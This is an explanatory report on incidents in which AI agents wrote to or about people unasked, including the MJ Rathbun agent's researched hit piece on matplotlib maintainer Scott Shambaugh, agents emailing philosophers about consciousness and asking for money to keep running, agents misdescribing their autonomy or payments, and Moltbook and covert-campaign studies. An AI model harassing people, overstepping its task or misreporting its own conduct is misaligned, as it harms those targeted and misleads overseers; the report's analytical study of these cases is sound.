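Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message, and dozens of users paid to tell Opus 4.6 to return the money. The largest payment, of 5,000 mana, came with the same request. Three of the agents then drafted a blog post about the affair that wrongly described these payments as the community spontaneously restoring Opus 4.6's funds after the theft.

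## Incident reports: agents that wrote to or about people unasked

Sage chose its agents' goals and published their logs, but when a stranger's agent writes to or about someone, that person usually has only the message. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Later that month, another agent sent a polite letter to a philosopher who studies AI consciousness. Both operators eventually came forward, but their accounts leave much unclear about what they decided and what they left to the software.

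### A closed pull request

MJ Rathbun worked on GitHub as "crabby-rathbun". It looked for bugs in scientific software and submitted pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or close. One of these went to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts.

Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, had found a small way to speed it up and wrote it up as a "good first issue", an easy task for people new to the project. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that describing and benchmarking the change took him longer than making it would have. The agent made the change in three places and reported that this cut the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

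Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for humans. Matplotlib also requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the work that falls on volunteer reviewers. The agent was right that Shambaugh had not assessed the code itself. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-specific to merge, whoever had submitted it. One reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human beginner would then have wasted the effort too. That is fair, although a beginner might have learned something from the maintainers' comments.

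The agent described what it did next in a post on its own website, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026):

1. It looked up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions, under the heading "Research the target".
2. It found that he had made at least seven similar performance improvements, one of them a 25% speed-up, and concluded that he was a hypocrite.
3. It wrote and published a post of about 1,100 words that put the rejection down to ego and insecurity.
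4. It posted a link to the attack under the closed request and tagged him. The link was broken, so it deleted the comment and tried again.

The lessons it listed included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the attack itself as saying that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

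The agent then apologised in a post also dated 11 February. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves the text, which begins "I crossed a line" and calls the earlier response "personal and unfair". The agent promised to read projects' policies before contributing, but the attack stayed online. Five days later, in *Monitoring Open Source Contributions* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent described a scheduled wake-up that checked its open requests every 30 minutes.

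Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. He did not count them, but his impression fits how the post was written. It told a simple story about prejudice, and readers had to read a long technical thread to check it.

He also thinks he was unusually well prepared. He used AI agents himself and had already identified the author as an AI agent, so he did not fear that an obsessive human might come after him. He had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and he had hours free that day to write a reply.

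### What the operator admitted

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a post that Shambaugh quotes at length, they called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak their personal data. They also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

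The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, answer comments and schedule its own reminders. The agent was also told to blog frequently about its work and its interactions on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of handling messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

These instructions explain much of the attack. The agent's routine included publishing a post about a rejected contribution and replying without permission. According to the operator, nobody assigned the target or the tone. If that is true, the attack would count as "delegated" on the four-step scale.

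The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. (The denial says "I did tell it what to say", but "did not" is clearly meant in context.) After the agent reported angry reactions, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional". They let the agent run for six more days and never explained why.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh had already described the harm in several widely read posts, so the "if" was hard to defend. He asked the operator to shut down the agent, and its GitHub account became inactive.

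### A combative persona file

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a rewritten version of OpenClaw's template. Its lines seem to come from at least three sources.

| Line in the file | Likely origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This file is yours to evolve" | OpenClaw | It is in the standard template |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | Operator | Misspelling, distinctly human voice |
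| "Always support the USA 1st ammendment" | Probably operator | Misspelling, though the operator does not remember when it appeared |
| "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" | Unknown | The operator does not remember when it appeared |
| "Have strong opinions" | Unknown | A harsher version of the template's "have opinions" |

The operator's uncertainty matters most for the section headed "Don't stand down", which includes the line about bullying. An agent with that instruction could easily treat a rejection as intimidation. The operator said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on and might have picked things up there. That is hard to believe of the free-speech line, which misspells "amendment", a mistake language models seldom make. The agent could have added the heading and the operator the sentence below it, but the simpler explanation is that the operator wrote both and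 forgot.

Several other lines look like AI writing, which Shambaugh counts as evidence that the agent edited its own file. This evidence is weak, because people often copy a persona they like or ask a chatbot to write one. In one sentence, "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", the pronouns are reversed for an instruction to the agent. Perhaps a model clumsily rewrote a request from its user, but it could have done that on the agent's machine or in an ordinary chat window.

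The file also lacks the current template's line about checking before taking public actions that nobody asked for. The file's "Only Real Rule" is not to be an asshole or leak private material, and it adds that "Everything else is fair game". Even if the missing line had been included, the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" would have conflicted with it.

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the document is. It contains no jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training, such as nested role-play or strings of odd characters). He points out that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write a piece like this one when asked on their websites. But the agent was working from a rejection, a standing order to respond, and a character who calls things out, so it never had to process a request for a hit piece. Looking up a developer's public work and writing a blog post against discrimination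 are each harmless on their own. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog argued similarly that a human instigator could have asked for just an emotional argument against discrimination.

The persona file, SOUL.md, does not fully explain the post. It includes the line "Brevity is mandatory", but the agent wrote 1,100 words. The agent followed the combative lines and either ignored the rule against being an asshole or did not judge the post to break it. Shapira and colleagues describe another file, AGENTS.md, as the main one governing an OpenClaw agent's behavior, but nearly all the discussion has been about SOUL.md.

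The experimental evidence here is only indirect. When Cloos and colleagues removed the persona file from five of their island agents, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities. An agent may therefore do unexpected things without an unusual persona. But stacking blocks is very different from reacting angrily, and personas strongly affect how agents write. Someone could give the same rejection to several models, half of them with Rathbun's file and half with the standard template, and count the attacks. The result would apply only loosely to this case, since the operator has not said which model was running that night.

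### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh assigned probabilities to the possible explanations. He gave 75% to one that has two versions, but did not divide that figure between them, and he suspects that the truth lies somewhere between the two.

| What happened | Shambaugh's odds | Step on the four-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, with a combative file that the operator wrote | 75%, shared with the next row | Delegated |
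| The agent acted alone, after editing its own file | 75%, shared with the row above | Self-revising |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | Approved, or close to it |
| A human posed as an agent | 5% | Written |

He has plenty of evidence against a human impostor. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours into that period. The agent produced two long posts in quick succession, with research and some obvious factual errors, faster than a person could have written them by hand. Their style was typical of AI, while the operator's own post rambled and had spelling mistakes. The operator's post also had curly apostrophes where the agent's had straight ones, which suggests that the operator used a word processor.

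On the other side, Shambaugh cites an early estimate that humans posing as agents produced about half the activity on Moltbook. That figure is weak evidence about a GitHub account that had been submitting code. Another reader thought the attack was too different in tone from the agent's earlier posts, and suspected that a person role-playing through the agent had taken the rejection personally. This is possible, but it would be a case of a human steering an agent, which falls within the 20%.

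Almost none of the evidence against an impostor helps show whether the operator ordered the post. If the operator had typed "call out his hypocrisy" at the right moment, the agent would still have researched and written the post at the same speed and in the same style, and it would have stayed active for the same 59 hours.

Shambaugh's 75% and 20% amount to odds of 3.75 to 1 for autonomy over direction. Starting from even odds, three independent clues that were each 1.5 times as likely under autonomy would give 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, so he doesn't need any single strong clue. He does need several that hold up, and some of his don't:

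- **The attack stayed online after the apology**, which he takes as a sign that no operator was present. But the operator admits to answering the agent when it reported the backlash.
- **The agent commented that it got guidance only after the incident.** In the same comment it said that "MJ (crabby-rathbun)" had deployed it, which is its own name. Shambaugh had earlier called the comment confused and advised against putting much stock in it.
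- **The agent apologised and attacked nobody else**, which does not look like trolling. But the apology may have been a response to "you should act more professional", and an operator who had ordered the attack could have lost their nerve.
- **The operator denies ordering it.** Confessing to neglect looks candid, but it is also the lesser charge, and someone who had given the order would have every reason to confess to it.

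There are also some grounds for suspicion. The operator remained anonymous and apologised half-heartedly, and OpenClaw was attracting so much hype that a rogue agent was a good way to get attention. Someone launched a RATHBUN memecoin within an hour or two of the story going viral, though Shambaugh thinks they were probably an opportunist with no connection to the agent.

It still seems more likely that the agent wrote the post on its own, because its standing instructions were enough to produce it. To direct the agent, the operator would have had to send another message, and there is no trace of one. But all the available evidence comes from GitHub, which would not have recorded a private message. The odds of nearly four to one mostly reflect how much Shambaugh believes the operator.

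Data on the operator's machine could have settled much of this. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, describes where an investigator would find the persona files and the identity of the model. Shambaugh had asked for the history of SOUL.md before the operator came forward, but he got only the final version. In a farewell notice, the operator announced that the virtual machine would be permanently deleted.

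Shambaugh argues that whether a person ordered the attack or the agent acted on its own matters less than people think, since targeted harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace in either case. That is true for the person attacked, but the difference matters more to anyone trying to prevent the next attack. A requirement to identify operators would deter someone who orders an attack. It would do less about an agent whose behavior drifts while its owner isn't looking, and an enforced approval step would be more useful there. The commenter who doubted that anyone had to ask for a "hit piece" also warned that blurring the difference lets people pass off deliberate conduct as a software error.

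The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer during a test in July 2026. The institute ran the test itself and could replay the scenario, which nobody can do with the MJ Rathbun incident.

### Letters about consciousness

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher then at the University of Cambridge, received an email in late February with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". The sender introduced itself as Claude Sonnet, "running as a stateful autonomous agent with persistent memory across sessions". It discussed his recent work on AI minds, which it said "addresses questions I actually face". Shevlin posted about the email, and Futurism quotes his remark that it "would all have seemed like science fiction just a couple years ago".

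flyingpenguin's *Cambridge Philosopher Says Anthropic Sent Russell's Teapot to His Inbox* objected that the only evidence of an AI sender was the email's own claim. At that point the objection was sound. It took most of a month for the operator to come forward. He was Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, who told Fast Company for *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* that he had built the agent in 306 lines of code. He gave it memory, web access and a limited amount of credit, and told it to decide "what it wants to do" and "who it will become".

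*AGI fork* (2026), a copy of what appears to be the agent's code repository, includes part of its diary. On 26 and 27 February, the agent woke every four or five hours and read a total of eight theories of consciousness. It failed three times to get into LinkedIn and emailed Yue for help. Its balance fell from $72.99 to $65.76 between two wake-ups, so at that rate it could afford about nine more. After finishing its reading list, it decided to move on to "writing and engagement". It also noted that Yue had let it change its own instructions, schedule and identity.

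The letter was therefore delegated, and the agent also had permission to revise itself. Yue says the agent also wrote to two other researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. Neither replied. Shevlin did, but the agent could not read his reply, perhaps because of a bug.

Metodo Viral's *Communication between AI and philosopher reignites debate over AI consciousness* covers an exchange between Shevlin and Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics. Birch replied that the model was playing a character it had been assigned. Shevlin answered that an apt letter nobody had prompted was itself new. They were not really contradicting each other, since Birch was talking about what we can learn about the model from the letter and Shevlin about the fact that it arrived. Shevlin does not regard the letter as strong evidence of consciousness. He told Fast Company that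 models tend to talk about consciousness because they learn from people, who talk about it too.

Yue's account gives each of them some support. He told a language model that it was free, that its money was running out and that it should work out who to become, and a lot of fiction starts that way. But he did not write the character of an AI that worries about its own mind, so "assigned" is a little too strong. "Unprompted" also needs qualifying, because although nobody told the agent to write to Shevlin, its prompt required it to find something to want.

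Other researchers have received such letters. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario*, which draws on a New York Times report, describes an email to Cameron Berg, who had published a paper on language models that report subjective experience. "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on Claude Opus 5, wrote to offer him its "first-person access" to the questions he studies. Its testimony would be flawed as research evidence because the agent knew Berg's work and what he was looking for, and could simply repeat his framework back to him.

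An agent wrote to Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asking him to help pay for its continued existence. It added, "The numbers are what they are. I wanted you to see them." Truth Terminal had made a similar pitch to Marc Andreessen, with much more success. Tom's Guide does not name an operator for either the letter to Ord or the one to Berg. Either an operator short of credit or an agent that could see its balance might well have come up with the appeal to Ord.

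### How incidents become evidence

On the Friday after the attack on Shambaugh, the technology site Ars Technica withdrew its article about the attack, which contained quotations attributed to his blog that he had never written. He suspected that the writers had asked a chatbot to fetch quotes, and that it had made some up because his site blocks AI scrapers. Ars Technica then admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility.

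Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, because more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame and Ars Technica had a reputation to protect. He had no such recourse against the agent. (The later section on laws covers whether he could sue the operator for defamation.) He also asked Ars Technica to restore the text and explain exactly what was wrong with it, because some people took the retraction to mean the attack never happened.

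Later sources have added less obvious errors. Longterm Wiki's summary of the agent's apology misreads "truce" as a joke about software, describing a user who made peace with matplotlib's design after much frustration. Wilson and colleagues did not let their agents edit their own persona files, in order to prevent the "personality drift documented in" Shambaugh's account. The precaution was sensible, but Shambaugh had offered drift only as one possibility and never had the file's history.

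The number of reports can also mislead, because most coverage of the attack depends on Shambaugh, the operator and the agent's blog. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026), for example, reproduces one of Shambaugh's own posts, and the database groups it with other reports of the same incident. Shambaugh has been careful to publish evidence against his own view, but he was the victim, and only the operator knows what they typed.

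Incidents also have to be striking before the public hears of them. Yue's agent wrote three letters, and the project became known because one recipient, Shevlin, studied AI consciousness and posted about it. The two unanswered letters are known only because Yue mentioned them. Publicity can then produce more incidents, as when other agents saw Shevlin's post and emailed him follow-up questions. A growing number of reports might mean that agents are writing to more people, or that more people have learned to recognise such incidents and tell journalists.

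Estimating how often agents attack people requires counting the rejections they accepted without complaint. This is partly possible for MJ Rathbun, because Shambaugh has published the account's GitHub activity as a spreadsheet. That count would give a rate for only one agent with one persona file, and most operators have never published even that much.

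## Moltbook: measuring how much of an agent-only network was autonomous

Moltbook has given researchers a great deal of data on many agents at once, which they need to estimate how often agents act on their own. The forum opened in the last week of January 2026. Agents post and comment in topical communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

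Shambaugh had cited an early estimate that humans posing as agents produced about half of Moltbook's activity. Li's similar figure in *The Moltbook Illusion*, 54.8%, is a share of authors rather than activity, and it counts agents whose posting times suggest that a human sometimes prompted them. Even this weaker claim depends on how much one can infer from timing.

### An open database and 17,000 owners

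Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that AI had written all of the site's code. On 31 January researchers at the security firm Wiz reported that anyone could read the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes exposed login tokens for 1.5 million agents, which would have let an outsider post as any of them. Anyone could also change existing posts, which one of the researchers confirmed by editing one. Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz reported the problem. Even without the leak, a person could publish as an "agent" with a simple web request, because the site had no way to check whether an AI was involved. Later analyses therefore can't rule out that people faked some of the early posts, votes and scores.

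The database listed only 17,000 human owners, one for every 88 agents. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio is good evidence that the count of 1.5 million agents was meaningless, since anyone could register agents in bulk with a short script. It is weaker evidence about who wrote the posts, because most registered agents never posted (Li found 55,932 that had by 10 February) and an agent with an owner can still write posts on its own.

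Meta announced on 10 March that it had bought the site. Republic World's *Meta Acquires AI Agent Social Network Moltbook* (2026) reports that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta did not disclose the price. A spokesperson praised the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory", according to Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026).

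The forum lasted longer than early observers expected. Li wrote that it had largely wound down by 6 February, but *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its public counter stood at 3.3 million posts and 17.9 million comments on 7 June. There is less information about the months since. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, analyses over 4 million posts, which suggests that agents were still posting after June. Also in October, a new rival advertised itself as better than "Moltbook (Meta)", according to a machine-written summary, ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026).

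### What the gaps between posts can reveal

Li's method relies on the scheduled wake-up. An agent that nobody disturbs should post at fairly even intervals, while an operator who tells it to post something right now breaks the rhythm. To measure this, Li calculated each author's coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

Suppose an agent's posts are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours apart. The mean gap is 4 hours. The squared differences from the mean are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.4, so the standard deviation is about 0.63 hours. Dividing that by the mean gives a CoV of about 0.16. Another agent's gaps are 1, 1, 14, 2 and 2 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the squared differences average 25.2, so the standard deviation is about 5.02 hours and the CoV is about 1.25.

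Li classified the 9,838 authors who had posted at least five times by 10 February. Li excluded comments because an agent may answer a mention at any hour.

| CoV | Authors | Share | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| Above 1.0 | 5,387 | 54.8% | Human-influenced |

The other 82% of authors posted too rarely to classify. The paper also retains an earlier calculation that required only three posts, in which 26.5% looked autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced. Some authors who seemed regular over a few days proved irregular over two weeks. The headline figure is therefore quite sensitive to the length of the observation period and to which authors are included.

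### Irregular agents and regular humans

An agent can post irregularly without human involvement, because at any wake-up it may decide that it has nothing to add. If it wakes every four hours and posts at random half the time, its CoV will be about 0.71, which Li counts as unclear. In general, an agent that wakes at regular intervals and posts with probability p each time has a CoV of √(1 − p). It has to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to score below 0.5, so the method classifies mainly talkative agents as autonomous.

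Interruptions can push the CoV above 1, although holding back posts in this way can't. Many people run agents on their own computers. If an agent on a laptop posts every hour from 9:00 to 17:00 and the laptop is off at night, each day has eight one-hour gaps and one sixteen-hour gap, which gives a CoV of 1.77.

Lai and colleagues used a looser test on a larger dataset, which runs to 15 June. They took the logarithm of each gap, which greatly reduces the effect of one very long gap, and calculated the median distance of these values from their median. With natural logarithms, an agent passes if at least half of its gaps are within a factor of about 2.7 of its median gap. The invented examples below all pass, including those that Li would label human-influenced.

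| Posting pattern | CoV | Li's label | Score on Lai and colleagues' test (limit 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours | 0.16 | Autonomous | 0 |
| Gaps of 1, 1, 14, 2 and 2 hours | 1.25 | Human-influenced | 0.69 |
| Hourly in the daytime, off at night | 1.77 | Human-influenced | 0 |
| Nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 48 | 1.57 | Human-influenced | 0 |

Of the 38,199 agents that had at least ten posts or comments and went silent for over a week no more than once, 30,076 (79%) passed. The two samples differ in other ways too, since this one includes comments and leaves out agents that soon disappeared. Still, a reader could call most of Moltbook's agents autonomous or most of them human-influenced, depending on the test. Passing also doesn't prove that an agent is autonomous, because a person who posts by hand two or three times a day could easily pass.

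Regular timing can make an agent look autonomous even when a person decided what it would say. A person can write twenty posts in an evening and schedule them, or write a persona file that dictates every opinion the agent will express. One of the agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on Moltbook had rules that began "You have FULL autonomy to act independently on Moltbook" and included "better to engage than stay silent". An agent with those rules would post often and perhaps regularly, partly because a person had told it to engage. *When Agents Talk* describes Moltbook's agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, though it says some operators probably give them a lot of latitude.

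In one case in Li's data, precise timing points to a human. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of the comments in the first batch of data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart. Li plausibly attributes this to somebody's script. But Li then treats regular timing as a sign of autonomy in posts and of human manipulation in comments, so timing alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

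The content of the posts is an obvious check on the timing-based classification. If humans are prompting the irregular authors, those authors might be expected to advertise more, or to write more posts that read like completed errands. In the full dataset, Li found no significant association between such signs and timing (the strength was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1), though other passages in the paper still report the stronger association found in the first ten days. The full-dataset result doesn't refute the method, since an agent can advertise unprompted and a person can prompt a philosophical essay. But it leaves the classification without independent support, and Li had no set of posts whose true origin was known.

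### The shutdown as a check

Li's main evidence therefore comes from an outage. After the database leak, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that irregular timing indicates human involvement.

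The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the 36.9% comes from the earlier calculation. The difference shrinks from about 51 percentage points to 33 when the final figure of 54.8% is used instead. The test also can't separate the groups as cleanly as Li suggests, because every agent needed a human to reconnect it. A quick return shows that the owner was paying attention. Attentive owners may well prompt their agents more, but some of them probably just restarted the schedule.

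A more serious problem is that the shutdown creates irregular timing. An agent that posted every four hours before and after the shutdown would have one gap of about 48 hours, like the last example in the table, and its CoV would rise to 1.57. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing this one. If this gap stayed in the data, almost any agent that had posted before the shutdown and returned promptly would look human-influenced.

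That would also explain a contradiction in the paper. When Li classified authors within three-day windows, which mostly exclude the long gap, the share that looked autonomous was highest just after the restart, at 47.9%. Li attributes this to scheduled agents resuming without manual reconfiguration before human operators returned. That explanation is the reverse of the main finding and hard to reconcile with the cancelled tokens. Calculating each author's CoV separately before and after the shutdown would probably resolve the contradiction.

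The dates of the shutdown are also uncertain. The methods section gives a start of 17:35 UTC on 31 January and a restart at 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. Elsewhere the paper gives a start date of 1 February, which fits both the 44-hour figure and Wiz's report that its researchers were still editing a live post that night. But Li used the earlier date to separate posts from before and after the breach. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

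### Where the viral posts came from

Li also looked for the first author to mention each of six themes that had made headlines, and none was clearly autonomous. The first authors to mention consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency posted at irregular intervals. The first anti-human author's timing fell between regular and irregular, with a CoV of 0.88. Those who started the "my human" and secret-language posts had posted too little to classify.

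That result would be unsurprising even if timing were unrelated to going viral. Only 15.3% of classifiable authors counted as autonomous, so four authors picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847⁴). The first author to use a keyword also may not be the one who made the theme popular. For example, Li's search for consciousness included common words such as "existence", and the post it found was about error correction in fields from quantum computing to neuroscience.

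Li's second argument is that the themes faded after the restart, when operators had to make an effort to return. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total. But posts with the phrase "my human" also fell to about a quarter of their former share, which Li attributes to a disruption of the platform's own suggestions. Themes can also fade because they were fads, so a decline alone doesn't show that humans wrote the posts.

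There is more direct evidence that people faked or promoted some of the screenshots. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most viral ones either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. This evidence doesn't extend to the thousands of ordinary posts about consciousness, a subject that models readily write about, as Shevlin's correspondents did.

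"Human-influenced" is a much weaker description than "written by humans". An operator who types out a whole post and one who only says "post something about religion" would break the agent's rhythm in the same way, so they look the same in the timing data. Li calls the famous posts "human performances staged through AI intermediaries", and "performances" covers both cases.

### What operators say they do

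Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 operators in July and August 2026 and then surveyed 53. The interviews suggest that operators influenced their agents mostly through the material, direction and limits they supplied, and left individual posts to the agents.

The operators varied widely in how much they cared about the posts. One, who used his agent for promotion, "didn't really care too much" about the content as long as the posts got upvotes and avoided the spam filter. Another deliberately gave his agent no narrow task and talked to it at length about books and ideas. "I gave my agent a library card", he said. A third ran an investment commentator. By its own account, it worked from a daily briefing he supplied, and filters in the code blocked most of its drafts.

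In the survey, 50 of the 53 operators had also changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. One interviewee noticed that his agent was "always responding to the same stuff" and widened its subject from food prices to finance. Such an agent can still post on a regular schedule, so the posting-interval method would count it as autonomous even if its operator changes its setup every week.

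The researchers also had operators question their agents. One agent replied that it could not post replies without its operator's approval, and reflected on how this approval made its agency possible. The operator told the researchers that there was no approval step and that the agent posted and replied automatically every three hours. The agent may have been repeating a rule from its persona file that nobody had enforced in code. An agent's description of its own autonomy is poor evidence, even when the agent has no apparent reason to mislead.

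People are not perfectly reliable on this subject either, and these 11 were an unusual group. All were men, most had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had sought out many of them because their agents wrote unusually varied posts. Of the 285 people invited to the survey, 18.6% gave usable answers, and someone running a spam farm would have had little reason to reply. The study shows several ways in which a human can shape an agent that posts by itself, but it doesn't measure what share of Moltbook each accounts for.

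### Whether the agents converse

Whoever prompted them, the agents seldom held a conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments by 6,159 agents from the network's first three and a half days, up to 31 January. The first comment on a post typically came within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. About a third of messages were exact copies, including thousands of advertisements for a Trump memecoin.

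Estimates of reciprocity differ widely. In Holtz's data, when one agent had replied to another, there was a 19.7% chance that the second had also replied to the first. Li's figure, for data that mostly end on 5 February, is 1.09%. Holtz counted replies to comments as well as to posts, but there were too few replies to comments to explain the gap. Li's network covers a longer period and more agents than Holtz's but has slightly fewer links, so it may be missing data. Both figures are below the 20% to 70% that the two papers cite for human social networks. A fairer comparison would use replies on Reddit over the same number of days.

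The agents' routines may account for much of this. In Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts between two agents came through new posts with fewer than ten upvotes. An agent that activates, comments on the newest posts and goes idle again may never check for replies. *Form Without Function* (April 2026) supports this explanation. It found that hard limits on the platform changed behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance. In Li's data, likewise, only 2.5% of posts followed the platform's suggested topics.

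*Form Without Function* uses these changes to separate the effects of the instructions from those of the models. It attributes posting volume, comment rates and spam to the instructions because they shifted when the instructions did, and attributes the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary, which did not shift, to the models. This is a crude version of testing for dispositions by changing an agent's files and checking which behaviors persist. Other things changed on Moltbook at the same time, including which agents were active, but a tone that persists across thousands of operators and several rule changes does seem to come from the models.

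### Whether they influence one another

Two studies from February seem to disagree about whether agents respond to approval. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) compared each agent's posts in batches of ten (neither Li is the Li of the timing study). They checked whether the next batch moved closer in meaning to the most upvoted posts and away from the least upvoted, and found that it did so no more than when they shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post had no measurable effect either. The agent's next 20 posts were no more similar to that post than its previous 20.

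*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that agents posted more after a highly upvoted post and that their content then drifted away from their stated personas. These results are compatible, since votes might affect how much an agent writes without leading it to any particular subject. An operator might also see a popular post and tell the agent to write more, which would look the same in the data. An agent can learn only from votes that its framework shows it and its memory retains, so a null result doesn't prove that models are indifferent to approval.

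*MoltNet* reports that agents adopted the customs of particular communities and objected when others broke them. It also found that hostile early posts made later replies in a thread more hostile, though the agents usually withdrew before a quarrel escalated. Li and colleagues found no lasting leaders, and agents often invented answers when asked to name influential accounts. A community can have local customs without famous members, so these findings are compatible. *MoltNet* calls the hostility "contagious", but that word may overstate the social influence involved. A model reads the earlier replies in a thread and can match their tone, as Grok did in hateful threads, without being changed by them. The case for influence would be stronger if the same agents stayed hostile in their next thread.

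The studies also differ on whether agents grow more alike. Li and colleagues saw no general convergence in the first weeks. Lai and colleagues, using data up to June, found that individual agents became more repetitive. They scored how varied each account's posts were within a week, on a scale where 0 means identical texts and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Among accounts followed for eight weeks, agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79. Over their first four weeks, agents' scores fell by 0.013 per week, while Reddit users' scores did not fall. The evidence that agents also became more like one another was much weaker. An agent can keep returning to the same subject without becoming more like other agents.

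Moltbook as a whole looks more like a human network. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that a few agents did most of the posting and that attention to posts faded over time, as on human forums. Holtz found that short chains of contacts connected nearly everyone, but cautioned that such patterns also arise in networks that aren't social. A few very active accounts commenting on everybody's posts would be enough to link agents that never interact directly.

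### From an agent-only forum to a mixed one

The posting-interval method would lose most of its usefulness on X or Reddit. Irregular posting on Moltbook may indicate human involvement because every account there is supposed to be an agent, but people on ordinary forums normally post irregularly. Very regular timing could still reveal some unattended agents, but an operator can hide it by adding random delays.

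Moltbook's thin conversations are also weak evidence of how agents behave among people. They were thin largely because agents were replying to other agents that never came back. A person who gets a reply may write again, and a framework that passes on mentions will prompt the agent to answer. Human members can also complain to moderators, who banned two of the AI Village's agents from Reddit. Flooding seems more likely to happen among people too, because four accounts could write a third of Moltbook's comments without needing anyone to respond. It didn't matter much on Moltbook because few people were trying to hold a discussion there.

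The habits that *Form Without Function* attributes to the models should carry over too, though they may be hard to see in a single post. Lai and colleagues measured how far texts were from their nearest counterparts on Reddit, and agents' posts scored 0.47 on average, against 0.43 for posts by other Reddit users. The difference in variety was far larger. In the eight-week comparison, every agent's week of posts was less varied than the median Reddit user's. Some of this difference probably reflects Moltbook's narrow range of subjects, since agents there write a lot about being agents. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, a moderator who suspects an account will learn more from reading a week of its posts than from studying any single one.

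## Investigations of covert campaigns run by agents

People reading Moltbook knew that its accounts were meant to be agents. A covert campaign is coordinated posting that hides both who runs it and the fact that its accounts are automated, so its audience has no reason to ask how much a human decided. Evidence about such campaigns comes from journalists, US officials, a watchdog group, and the companies whose platforms or models the campaigns used. Each sees a different part of a campaign, and they can describe the same one quite differently.

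### Hundreds of agents on Chinese models

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run social media campaigns. According to its sources, the operators built hundreds of agents on open Chinese models, which anyone can download and modify. With minimal human involvement, the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated the accounts' messages. US officials considered this one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

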